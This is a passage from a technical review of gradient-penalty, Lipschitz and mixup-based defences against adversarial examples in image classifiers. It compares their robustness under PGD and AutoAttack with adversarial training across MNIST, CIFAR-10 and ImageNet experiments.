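| l2, 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |
| l-infinity, 0.050 | 90.32 | 95.46 | 97.34 | 97.44 |
| l-infinity, 0.100 | 25.00 | 70.05 | 86.47 | 88.67 |
| l-infinity, 0.150 | 0.00 | 12.57 | 38.42 | 47.76 |

Johnson and Rim stress that their penalty matches PGD-3 up to an l2 budget of 0.020 and PGD-40 up to 0.012. This is weak evidence, because attacks this small hardly harm an undefended network. At 0.010, the accuracy of the undefended network and that of the PGD-40 network differ by three test images.

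The larger budgets are more informative. At an l2 budget of 0.100, the penalty raises robust accuracy by 17 points and PGD-40 training raises it by 22.2, so the penalty achieves about three quarters of PGD-40's improvement. The share is similar at an l2 budget of 0.150 and at an l-infinity budget of 0.100. It drops to about a quarter at an l-infinity budget of 0.150, where PGD-40 is ahead by 35 points. Johnson and Rim attribute this decline to the expansion, which describes the network only near the clean image. At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, which is usual for MNIST, neither their network nor the PGD-trained networks keep useful accuracy.

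The network's robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking. At an l2 budget of 0.075, it kept 94.94% accuracy when AutoAttack was run on it directly and 97.28% on adversarial examples made for a second network trained the same way. With gradient masking, the transferred examples would often have reduced accuracy more than the direct attack.

The penalised network was the best of 25 random initialisations, chosen by validation accuracy, so its results may be better than a typical run's. The experiments cover only MNIST, where even PGD-40 training barely changes clean accuracy.

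Restraining the network along a few directions per image can thus give much of the benefit of adversarial training on an easy dataset, at least when the directions are derived from the network and change with its weights. Johnson and Rim compared their directions with random ones when they attacked the network but not when they trained it, so it is unknown how much of the benefit depends on the choice of directions.

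## Experiments with penalties on the whole input gradient

The full gradient penalty takes about as much computation per step as a data-direction penalty, but it limits the slope of the loss in every direction. If a network stays vulnerable after training has flattened the loss in every direction at the training points, flattening it in only a few directions is unlikely to work better. The early experiments used weak attacks or produced modest robustness. The strongest result, from 2024, comes within five percentage points of multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, but it depends on smooth activation functions.

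### One-step and transferred attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the squared l2 penalty on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, greyscale SVHN images and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They attacked the networks with FGSM, both untargeted and targeted at a chosen wrong class, and with the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes only a few pixels. For comparison, they also trained networks on an equal mix of clean images and FGSM examples with a maximum perturbation of 0.3.

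Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked each network with adversarial examples made for the others. On these examples, the penalised networks generally beat the adversarially trained ones at budgets above 0.3, and sometimes did slightly worse at smaller ones. They give the accuracies only as curves. Training with the penalty took slightly more than twice as long per batch as standard training, and their adversarial training took about three times as long.

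These gains would probably not hold up against AutoAttack. FGSM follows the slope at the clean image, which the penalty reduces, and Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty strength λ by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples. They acknowledge that the penalised networks seem vulnerable to white-box attacks. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results on SVHN, but the resulting networks still failed on examples made for a penalised network.

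A small study with 11 people suggests that the penalty forces an attacker to make images look more like the target digit. Participants thought JSMA examples made for the penalised MNIST network looked most like the target digit in 16.4% of cases, against 2.0% for an undefended network.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Jacobian of the class scores instead. They applied the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, so it can also protect an existing network. They report that on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it defended against the FGSM and DeepFool attacks better than the input-gradient penalty, the cross-Lipschitz penalty and adversarial training did, and that its results against JSMA were competitive. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest decision boundary.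 Jakubovitz and Giryes report that the extra computation is one backpropagation step per update, although the exact penalty needs a gradient for every class score.

The penalty is motivated by a first-order bound, under which a successful attack must have an l2 norm of at least m/(√2 · ‖J‖_F), where m is the margin and J is the Jacobian at x. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average ‖J‖_F on MNIST for the original images and for the same images after DeepFool had altered them. The last column gives the average for the altered images divided by the average for the originals.

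| Training | Original images | DeepFool images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.140 | 0.188 | 1.34 |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 | 1.01 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 | 1.81 |

The penalty reduced the Jacobian at the original images by a factor of more than four. This alone does not prove robustness, because dividing every class score by four would shrink both the Jacobian and the margin fourfold. The ratios show a weakness of penalties applied at training points. With the penalty, the slope rises by three quarters between the original and the altered image, while with adversarial training it hardly changes. Part of this rise may be because DeepFool has to move an image further to fool a more robust network.

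### The masking objection and a reply

After Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined in 2018, researchers had good reason to distrust any method that produced small gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen this problem in defensive distillation, a rival defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled network's gradients were so small that FGSM usually left the image unchanged, but adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled it. Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks instead resisted transferred examples better than direct attacks. Gradient masking would not produce this pattern, but the pattern does not amount to strong robustness either.

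Finlay and Oberman answered the objection with a bound and with stronger attacks. For the bound, they replace the cross-entropy loss with the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability. This quantity is −m for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when the prediction is wrong. Let g be its gradient, ‖·‖_* the dual of the attacker's norm, and ω(ε) the largest amount by which it can exceed its linear approximation under any change of size ε. No attack of that size can succeed if

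ε‖g‖_* + ω(ε) < m.

A defence therefore needs a large margin, a small gradient and a small linearisation error. Gradient masking reduces the gradient but either shrinks the margin or increases the linearisation error. For example, dividing all the scores by a large number flattens the probabilities and shrinks the margin to almost nothing.

Finlay and Oberman estimated these quantities for CIFAR-10 networks under the l2 norm. The undefended network had an average gradient norm of 3.05 and an ω(0.5) of 1.80. At a budget of 0.5, these values make the left side of the inequality about 3.3, but a margin between probabilities cannot exceed 1. For a network trained with the penalty at λ = 1, the values were 0.35 and 0.02, so a margin of about 0.2 would be enough at an image with an average gradient. Training with PGD-7 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 gave similar values, 0.40 and 0.02. However,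 they estimated ω by sampling and found images on which the resulting bound was wrong, so the bound does not guarantee robustness.

The empirical test used four attacks on each of 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful change to each image. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack use gradients, the Boundary attack does not, and the LogBarrier attack searches near the decision boundary instead of starting from the gradient at the clean image. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, as expected without gradient masking, but another attack did better on a significant share.

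The table gives accuracy in percent for a 34-layer ResNeXt, a type of residual network, under l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. The penalty is the squared l1 norm, and all training ran on a single graphics card.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.82 |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.10 |
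| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.15 |

At 2/255, the stronger penalty comes within two points of the best adversarially trained network with less than half the training time. At 8/255, it is 12.7 points behind. Finlay and Oberman describe the gap as about five points at both budgets, but at 8/255 it is that small only against the network trained at 2/255. The short finite-difference step may partly explain the larger gap, since it moves each pixel 174 times less than an attack at 8/255.

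Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet networks became well known for training quickly. A ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, took about 33 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards with the squared l2 penalty, compared with 20.3 hours without it. At λ = 1, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes) was 89.74% on clean images, 47.21% at an l-infinity budget of 2/255 and 4.07% at 8/255. The penalty was designed for l2 attacks, and it roughly tripled the average l2 distance to an adversarial example, from 0.55 to 1.75. Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison, so the experiment shows that the penalty can be used at this scale, but not that it matches adversarial training.

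### Why a small gradient is not enough

The term ω(ε) matters because a loss can be flat at the training point and still curve upwards. Suppose the loss rises along some direction as ½κr², where r is the distance from x and κ is the curvature. The slope at x is zero, so the full gradient penalty is also zero. With κ = 20 and an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can still raise the loss by 2.5.

Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and others proposed in 2019, targets this error directly. It measures

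γ = the largest value of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ| over all δ within the budget,

where g is again the gradient of the ordinary loss L. For any such δ, the rise in loss is at most |g · δ| + γ. Training can therefore limit the attacker by keeping both terms small. In the example above, γ is 2.5 and the penalty would act on it. Finding the worst δ takes a search within the budget, however, so the method gives up part of the computation that a gradient penalty saves.

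### ImageNet with smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to the plain penalty at the clean image and applied it to a modern architecture. Their main network was Swin-B, a vision transformer, which they trained for 100 epochs from weights that others had already trained on ImageNet. A run of this length takes about a week on eight V100 graphics cards. The objective was

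0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225.

The penalty divides ε by σ because the network's input images have had their pixel values divided by about σ, so a pixel change of ε becomes about ε/σ at the input. The term (ε/σ)‖g‖₁ is then the first-order increase in loss from the worst attack of size ε = 4/255. With equal weights on the loss and the penalty, the objective would be proportional to the linearised loss under attack. The chosen weights make the penalty's weight 1.5 times that of the loss.

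The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack with l-infinity budgets, and the measured time per batch.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.749 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.848 |
| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.943 |

At 4/255, the penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, with slightly higher clean accuracy and 63% of the training time per batch. Both methods took longer than expected from the earlier count of matrix products. The penalty took 2.5 times as long as standard training instead of 2.0, and adversarial training took 3.9 times as long instead of 3.0. The ratio between the two is still close to the expected two thirds.

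A stronger penalty narrows the gap further. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the weight of the classification loss to 0.6 gave 52.48% robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the first penalised network for another 30 epochs with these weights, which brought the total training time to about 82% of that for 100 epochs of PGD-3.

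### Tests for masking

These figures need no further discount for weak attacks, because they already come from AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran several checks on the penalised network at 4/255:

- PGD with 100 steps left an accuracy of about 54%, so the full ensemble found only a few more adversarial examples than the gradient attack alone.
- The same attack run on the adversarially trained network and transferred to the penalised one left 63.59%, so it did less damage than the direct attack.
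- Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's iterative attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

On CIFAR-10, they trained an 18-layer residual network with the penalty for 300 epochs. For perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy fell 7.1 points, from 46.66% under a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts to 39.60% under AutoAttack. With PGD-3 adversarial training, accuracy fell 6.8 points, from 48.85% to 42.05%. The penalty therefore does not appear to weaken PGD any more than adversarial training does. A 7.1-point drop would bring Finlay and Oberman's 41.31% to about 34% under AutoAttack, but the drop should be smaller because Finlay and Oberman had already kept the best of four attacks.

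The CIFAR-10 comparison is weaker evidence of how the penalty compares with good adversarial training. The penalised network had a clean accuracy of 77.74%, against 69.81% for the adversarially trained network, but both networks' robust accuracies are more than ten percentage points below the average in Bunzel's survey, which includes many larger networks. It is also unclear whether the adversarially trained network was trained on attacks of 8/255, since its budget is labelled as 4 in the results.

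### What changes when the activation is smooth

Earlier studies had used almost the same penalty with much less success, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether the activation function made the difference. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with a smooth alternative, either GELU or SiLU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by the logistic function of z. Both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. They fine-tuned the modified networks for three epochs to recover from the change, and gave the ReLU version the same fine-tuning. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the penalty or with PGD-3. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

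| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | PGD-3, clean | PGD-3, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. The penalised ReLU network lacked robustness and its clean accuracy also collapsed, so training had failed to find weights that satisfied both parts of the objective.

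Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain the failure by the abrupt changes in a ReLU network's gradient, which leave gradient descent with no guarantee of reducing the penalty. A single unit shows the problem. If its contribution to the loss is u · φ(wx + b), where φ is the activation function, the slope with respect to x is

s = u · w · φ′(z), with z = wx + b.

The derivative of this slope with respect to the bias b is u · w · φ″(z). For ReLU, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist, so the penalty provides no gradient for moving the corner away from the image. It can reduce the slope only by shrinking the weights, which the classifier also needs. For GELU, φ″(0) is about 0.8, so training can also reduce the slope by adjusting the bias.

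With a smooth activation, the slope at x also carries some information about nearby points. A ReLU unit with z = −0.001 contributes no slope, although a tiny change in the input can switch it on fully. A GELU unit at the same z already has about half its full slope, so the penalty acts on it before an attack makes z positive.

This result qualifies Etmann's argument that training on batches makes the jumps in the penalty harmless. The argument may hold at the modest penalty strengths of earlier work, but it does not hold at the strength needed here. Finlay and Oberman obtained some robustness with ReLU networks, possibly because their finite difference compares two points and can reflect a unit switching on between them. A data-direction penalty computed by double backpropagation would have the same problem with ReLUs, since it differentiates the same gradient.

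Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training crashed, even with smooth activations, if they used a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate. They used AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately, and started with a learning rate of 0.00001. Earlier experiments may have failed partly because they used neither an adaptive optimiser nor a low initial learning rate.

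### Why the gap grows with the budget

The penalised network is 0.4 points behind the PGD-3 network at 1/255 but 4.5 points behind at 4/255. The PGD-3 network was trained on attacks of size 4/255, and one trained on smaller attacks might do better at 1/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues extended the comparison to 32/255 with a 100-step PGD attack. The gap kept growing at first but always stayed below ten points.

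The loss at the clean images does not explain this gap. The average l2 norm of the gradient was 0.31 for both networks, and the average size of the largest curvature was 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the other. The differences appeared on the way from a clean image to an attacked one. The penalised network's loss started lower, but its gradient and curvature rose faster and its loss soon exceeded the other network's.

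A measure from Rocamora and others shows the same difference without following an attack. It takes two random points within the budget around an image and compares the loss at a point between them with the value on the straight line joining their losses. The average squared error was 0.00355 after standard training, 0.0000186 for the penalised network and 0.0000082 for the adversarially trained one. The penalty removed most of the curvature even though it acts only on slopes. It still left more than twice as much error as adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may overfit to the clean images, so that it is smoother at those images than near them.

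Applying the penalty at other points helped only slightly. Ten more epochs with Gaussian noise added to the images raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Training the adversarially trained network for one more epoch with the penalty at PGD-3 examples raised its robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%.

FGSM training with a random start needs less computation than the penalty, but on the same transformer it suffered catastrophic overfitting. Just before the collapse at epoch 43, the network's accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.8 points below that of the penalised network. By epoch 57, it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps. The penalty avoided this failure, but the study did not include later single-step methods such as N-FGSM, which might have matched the penalty in less time.

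### Controlling the direction of the gradient

In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained only the gradient's direction, not its length. They had noticed that the gradients of robust networks are largest at the edges of objects, while those of standard networks look like noise and are largest in flat regions. For each image, they computed an edge map, which has large values where neighbouring pixels differ, and penalised the angle between this map and the gradient of one class score, usually the score of a class the network considered likely.

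The resulting Swin-B had a clean accuracy of 76.80% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 35.02% at 4/255, about 62% of the AutoAttack accuracy from adversarial training. Using a direction computed from the data can therefore make a model substantially more robust. But this penalty constrains the direction of the whole gradient, while a data-direction penalty acts on only one component of it.

Small changes to this method made it fail. When the penalty used the gradient of the loss instead of a class score, training never brought the two directions closer together. When it used the absolute values of the class-score gradient, a ResNet-50 matched the edge map with a cosine of 0.96 but had only 2.80% accuracy under PGD-10. The gradient had the right size at each pixel, but its sign often flipped between neighbouring pixels. A network can therefore satisfy a gradient penalty almost completely without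 becoming robust if the penalty leaves part of the gradient, such as its sign, unconstrained.

### Penalising violations at noisy copies

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, try to limit a network's slope without computing an input gradient. They split the classifier into an embedding network φ, which turns an image into a short list of features, and a head that classifies those features. For each training image x they draw a noisy copy y = x + δ, where each entry of δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and add the penalty

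max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂² − K²‖x − y‖₂²).

The penalty is positive only if the network scales the distance between x and y by more than the target K, which Khan and colleagues set to 0.032. They used three heads: a linear layer, a support vector machine, and a prototype classifier that picks the class of the nearest learned example. The embedding networks were small, with two or three convolutional layers and ReLUs. Khan and colleagues give no training times. They put the added computation at one forward pass per batch, but training must also backpropagate through the noisy copy, so the work roughly doubles, as it does for the point-slope penalty.

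On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD-40 at an l-infinity budget of 0.20, while every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. Under FGSM it kept about 81%, so testing with this one-step attack alone would have overstated its robustness by 28 points. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 97.82% to 98.09%.

The penalty helped much less on the colour datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, at 64 by 64 pixels). It reduced the prototype classifier's clean accuracy from 79.18% to 76.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.40% to 67.19% on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues show the PGD accuracies for these datasets only as curves. The prototype head with the penalty was the most robust on CIFAR-10, while the support vector machine with the penalty had the highest accuracy under PGD on Imagenette. Their paper is inconsistent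 about the other heads on CIFAR-10, describing a clear gain from the penalty at small budgets in the results but none in the discussion.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest l2 change that succeeds, is more informative. For the prototype classifier, the penalty raised the average change needed from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST, but only from 0.387 to 0.414 on Imagenette, which is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.194 with and without the penalty. An average of 0.194 means that at most 39% of the attacked images can need a change larger than 0.5, the standard l2 budget, and the true share is probably much lower.

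The penalty also failed to enforce its target. The table gives the percentage of sampled pairs that violated the target at the end of training, with clean accuracy in brackets, also in percent. The penalty weight λ was 10 in the main experiments.

| Dataset | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 (98.47) | 25 (98.32) | 4 (98.08) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 (78.12) | 95 (75.54) | 40 (67.00) |
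| Imagenette | 98 (76.36) | 55 (66.49) | 13 (30.69) |

Even with no violations, random noise would be a poor test of the worst direction. If the embedding network is close to linear over the noise, the feature change is Jδ, where J is now the Jacobian of φ. On average, ‖Jδ‖₂² is σ²‖J‖_F² and ‖δ‖₂² is σ²d. Ignoring the cut-off at zero, the penalty therefore pushes ‖J‖_F² towards K²d, which is about 3.1 for CIFAR-10. A network could meet that target and still stretch one direction by √3.1 ≈ 1.8, which is 55 times K.

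The measured values imply a large stretch in at least one direction. On CIFAR-10 the average stretch along the noise was 0.081, which implies a ‖J‖_F of about 0.081 × √3,072 ≈ 4.5. The network has 64 output features, so J can stretch at most 64 perpendicular directions and must stretch one of them by at least 4.5/√64 ≈ 0.56, which is over 17 times the target. Khan and colleagues accordingly describe their robustness as empirical rather than certified.

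The experiments did not include AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, used only one random start for PGD, and had no adversarially trained network for comparison. The attacks also used a different loss for the prototype head than for the other two, which may account for part of its advantage under PGD. The paper reports that early experiments had mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, which made the network look much more robust than it was. The MNIST gain is large enough that some of it would probably survive AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the unchanged Carlini–Wagner distance suggests that little of the gain would remain.

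## Experiments with methods that use directions between examples

There seems to be no published test of the data-direction penalty under PGD or AutoAttack. Several related methods use the same or similar directions, and their theory and experiments give some idea of what the penalty would do. The most studied is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Expanded to second order, mixup's loss contains a form of the data-direction penalty.

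### Directions chosen by the designer

Tangent propagation, a method from 1991, penalises slopes along directions the designer selects, and computes those directions from small changes to each image. For rotation, a program rotates an image x by a tiny angle, subtracts the original, and divides by the angle. This gives a tangent vector τ, the direction in which the pixel values start to change as the image rotates. Training then penalises ‖Jτ‖₂², the squared rate at which the class scores change along τ.

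A data-direction penalty replaces τ, the tangent vector in tangent propagation, with the difference between two training images. If the images are nearly identical, such as the same digit at slightly different angles, their difference is close to a tangent vector, and the penalty amounts to tangent propagation without anyone specifying the transformations by hand. Two randomly chosen images are usually too far apart for this to hold.

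Tangent propagation was designed to improve accuracy on new images, two decades before adversarial examples were discovered in deep image classifiers. There is little reason to expect it to stop attacks. With ten tangent vectors for each CIFAR-10 image, the penalty would cover only about 10/3,072, or 0.3%, of the squared length of a perturbation in a random direction.

### Mixup as movement towards another example

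Mixup takes two training examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), draws a number t between 0 and 1, and trains on the input

z = x + t(x′ − x) with the label (1 − t)y + ty′.

Mixup blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label that is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". Experiments on CIFAR-10 often draw the mixing weight t uniformly between 0 and 1, and the calculations below assume this. Each blend replaces an ordinary training example, so mixup needs no extra passes through the network.

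Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, show that mixup is equivalent to a method that never blends labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss on a blend splits into two parts:

(1 − t)L(z, y) + tL(z, y′).

The first part is the loss for x moved a fraction t of the way to x′, with x's own label. The second is the loss for x′ moved a fraction 1 − t of the way to x, with x′'s own label. Every pair occurs in both orders, so the images in the second part can be renamed and the two parts combined. On average, mixup is then the same as moving each image towards a random partner, keeping the original label, and drawing t with density 2(1 − t) instead of uniformly.

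Archambault and colleagues call this method directional adversarial training, although it does not search for a harmful direction. On average, an example moves a third of the way to its partner, and a quarter of the examples move past the midpoint. An image of a cat can therefore move 80% of the way to an image of a dog and keep the label "cat". Dog images that move 20% of the way to cat images land in the same places four times as often, so the labels there average to the blend that mixup uses.

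The equivalence also suggests trying other distributions for t. If t were always tiny, the method would test the loss just beside each image, as the data-direction penalty does. Archambault and colleagues searched for better distributions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though not systematically, and the best ones they found still moved images an average of 29% and 33% of the way towards another image. By the earlier estimate, two random CIFAR-10 images are about 19.6 apart in l2 distance, so these moves are more than ten times as long as an l2 budget of 0.5. They measured only clean error, and the gain over mixup was small. On CIFAR-100, the test error was 24.93% with standard training, 21.94% with mixup and 21.86% with the new distribution.

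### The data-direction penalty inside mixup

The keep-the-label form makes it easy to see which slopes mixup penalises. Expand the loss around x to second order in t, and average over partners x′ with mean m:

L(x, y) + t · g · (m − x) + (t²/2) · the average of (x′ − x)ᵀH(x′ − x),

where g is the input gradient of the loss and H its Hessian. Under the density 2(1 − t), t averages 1/3 and t² averages 1/6, so the two added terms have weights of 1/3 and 1/12. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, derive this expansion for a general class of losses.

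Take a ReLU network with two classes and a single score f, where a positive score means class 1 and p is the predicted probability of that class. Wherever the network is linear, H equals p(1 − p)∇f∇fᵀ, and the second-order term becomes

(1/12) · p(1 − p) · the average of (∇f · (x′ − x))².

This is the point-slope penalty with unscaled directions, applied to the score instead of the loss. The factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the curvature penalty, shrinks as the network becomes more confident, but more slowly than the factor in the full gradient penalty.

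Mixup also has the same weakness as the penalty, because the average over partners weights directions by the covariance matrix S of the data. Zhang and colleagues show that this weighting helps generalisation. For a linear classifier trained on n examples with d input dimensions, their bound on the gap between training and test loss grows with √(rank(S)/n), while the bound for an ordinary penalty on weight size grows with √(d/n). Directions in which the data never vary do not count towards the rank of S. A classifier can be steep in those directions without affecting its predictions on clean test images, which do not vary there either, but an attacker can still perturb images along them.

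Structured gradient regularisation avoids this by computing its covariance from attacks, which requires extra passes through the network. In the two-axis example with g = (0.1, 5), an l2 attack points along g, so the attack covariance gives almost the full penalty, about 2,000 times what the data covariance gives.

### When the first-order term rewards steepness

The first-order term, g · (m − x), is the slope of the loss from the image towards the average image. It is not squared, so it can be negative. Training can then lower the total by making the loss fall more steeply in that direction.

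A simple case shows when this happens. If the inputs have mean zero and the two-class ReLU network has no bias terms (constants added inside its layers), its score satisfies f(x) = ∇f · x. With y equal to 0 or 1, the first-order term is then proportional to (y − p)f(x). For an image of class 1, this product is about 0.24 when the score is 2 and about −1.76 when the score is −2, which is a misclassification. The product is negative exactly when the network is wrong, which is common early in training.

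*MixupE* (Zou, Verma and colleagues, 2022) identified the problem for the general case of many classes. It split the first-order term into one part per class, each with a coefficient multiplying the length of that class's gradient. In two residual networks on CIFAR-10, the smallest coefficient over all images and classes was negative at the start of training. This shows that mixup increases some slopes, but not that it increases slopes on average.

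Their remedy, MixupE, adds the average of |g · (m − x)| to the mixup loss, which penalises slopes of either sign. Computing g would need another backward pass, so in practice they replace the slope with (e − p) · f(x). Here f(x) is now the vector of scores, p is the vector of probabilities, and e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This needs only a forward pass on the unblended images, and MixupE takes about 1.3 times as long as mixup. The substitution is exact if the data are centred and the network uses ReLUs and has no biases.

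An ablation on CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer residual network comes closest to testing a penalty along data directions without mixup:

| Training | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 24.68 |
| Mixup | 23.03 |
| Standard, plus the absolute slope term | 22.42 |
| Mixup, plus the absolute slope term (MixupE) | 20.23 |

The method in the third row resembles a point-slope penalty in which every image has the same partner, the average image. It improved clean accuracy by more than two points, so this kind of penalty does not always reduce it.

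It is less clear that flatter slopes caused the improvement. Zou and colleagues varied the weight of the term in MixupE from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the error stayed between 20.23% and 21.01%, with the best result at the smallest weight. A slope penalty should not work equally well at strengths a thousand times apart. Part of the gain may come from another change, such as passing clean images through batch normalisation during mixup training. The approximate term also does not measure slope directly. For a correctly classified image in the two-class case, it equals |f(x)| times the probability of the wrong class. This product peaks at 0.28 when |f(x)| is about 1.3, then falls towards zero as |f(x)| grows. A network can therefore reduce the term by becoming very confident, which is also a common cause of gradient masking.

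The main experiments on MixupE include tests on distorted images, with mixed results, but no adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-100 images rotated by up to 20 degrees, MixupE's accuracy was 62.23%, against 55.55% for mixup. On images zoomed out to 140%, MixupE's accuracy was 36.58%, against 41.81% for mixup.

### How far the proof of robustness reaches

Zhang and colleagues also prove that mixup bounds an approximate adversarial loss. The proof combines the second-order expansion above with several assumptions:

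- there are two classes, and training uses the logistic loss;
- the inputs have mean zero, and no training input is too close to zero;
- the classifier is linear, or a ReLU network without bias terms that behaves linearly near each input;
- every training input is already correctly classified.

Under these assumptions the first-order term is positive for every training image and equals (1/3)|y − p||f(x)|. Since f(x) = ∇f · x, the size of the score is ‖∇f‖₂‖x‖₂ times |cos|, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the score's gradient and the image. An l2 attack of size r raises the loss by r|y − p|‖∇f‖₂ to first order. The two expressions are equal when

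r = (1/3) · ‖x‖₂ · |cos|.

Mixup's first-order term therefore matches the first-order increase in loss from an attack of this size. Zhang and colleagues show that mixup's second-order term is at least as large as the attack's, even counting only the part that comes from the direction between the image and the mean. The mixup loss is then at least as large as the approximate loss under attack, so if the mixup loss is small, the other is too.

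The radius r is smaller than it looks. Substituting f(x) = ∇f · x back in gives

r = (1/3) · |f(x)|/‖∇f‖₂.

If the network is linear near x, |f(x)|/‖∇f‖₂ is the distance from x to the decision boundary, so the theorem covers attacks that go at most a third of the way to the boundary. Other distributions of t from the family that mixup uses change this fraction but keep it below one half, so the theorem never covers an attack large enough to change the linearised network's prediction.

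The radius also depends on the trained network, so the theorem does not guarantee robustness to any perturbation size chosen in advance. In the earlier example with one wide and one narrow feature, the radius the theorem covers at a class mean is at most 0.0067 for the linear classifier with weights (0.25, 25) and 0.33 for the one with weights (0.5, 0.005). The bound holds for both, although the first is 50 times easier to attack.

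For images, the radius depends on how well the gradient lines up with the image. If the cosine were typical of a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, about 0.018, a centred CIFAR-10 image of length 13.9 would have a radius of about 0.08, which covers l-infinity attacks of only about 0.4/255. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine in a small ReLU network trained on 100 random points in ten dimensions. The lowest value rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training, and the cosine exceeded 0.8 at several points. Cosines tend to be much larger in ten dimensions than in thousands, so these values are weak evidence about images.

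The expansion may also be inaccurate. An average mixup move on CIFAR-10 has an l2 length of about 6.5 and may cross many kinks in a ReLU network. The proof ignores these kinks because it assumes that the score has zero curvature. Zhang and colleagues found that the approximation closely followed the true mixup loss, but they checked it on a dataset with two input dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues attacked image classifiers only with FGSM. They trained two 16-layer wide residual networks on SVHN, one with mixup and one without, and attacked both on 1,000 test images. The mixup network was more accurate under attack. This is weak evidence about how mixup would perform under PGD or AutoAttack, because a network can do well under FGSM and much worse under PGD. They expect mixup alone to help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leave PGD to future work.

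### Shrinking a slope or matching it

A data-direction penalty pushes the slope towards zero, whereas Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) find in *On Mixup Regularization* that mixup trains the model's output to change with the image. They rewrite mixup as ordinary training on altered data. Each image and its label first move part of the way towards the average image and label, a quarter of the way when t is uniform. Random noise then changes the image and the label together, so an image displaced towards another class also gets more of that class's label.

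Because the two kinds of noise are linked, the resulting penalty is on the difference between the Jacobian J and a target matrix, rather than on J itself. For the squared loss, the target is close to the slope of a linear regression fitted to the training data. Mixup therefore encourages the network's output to change at about the same rate as the linear fit. The covariance of the data again weights the difference, so directions with little variance contribute little to the penalty.

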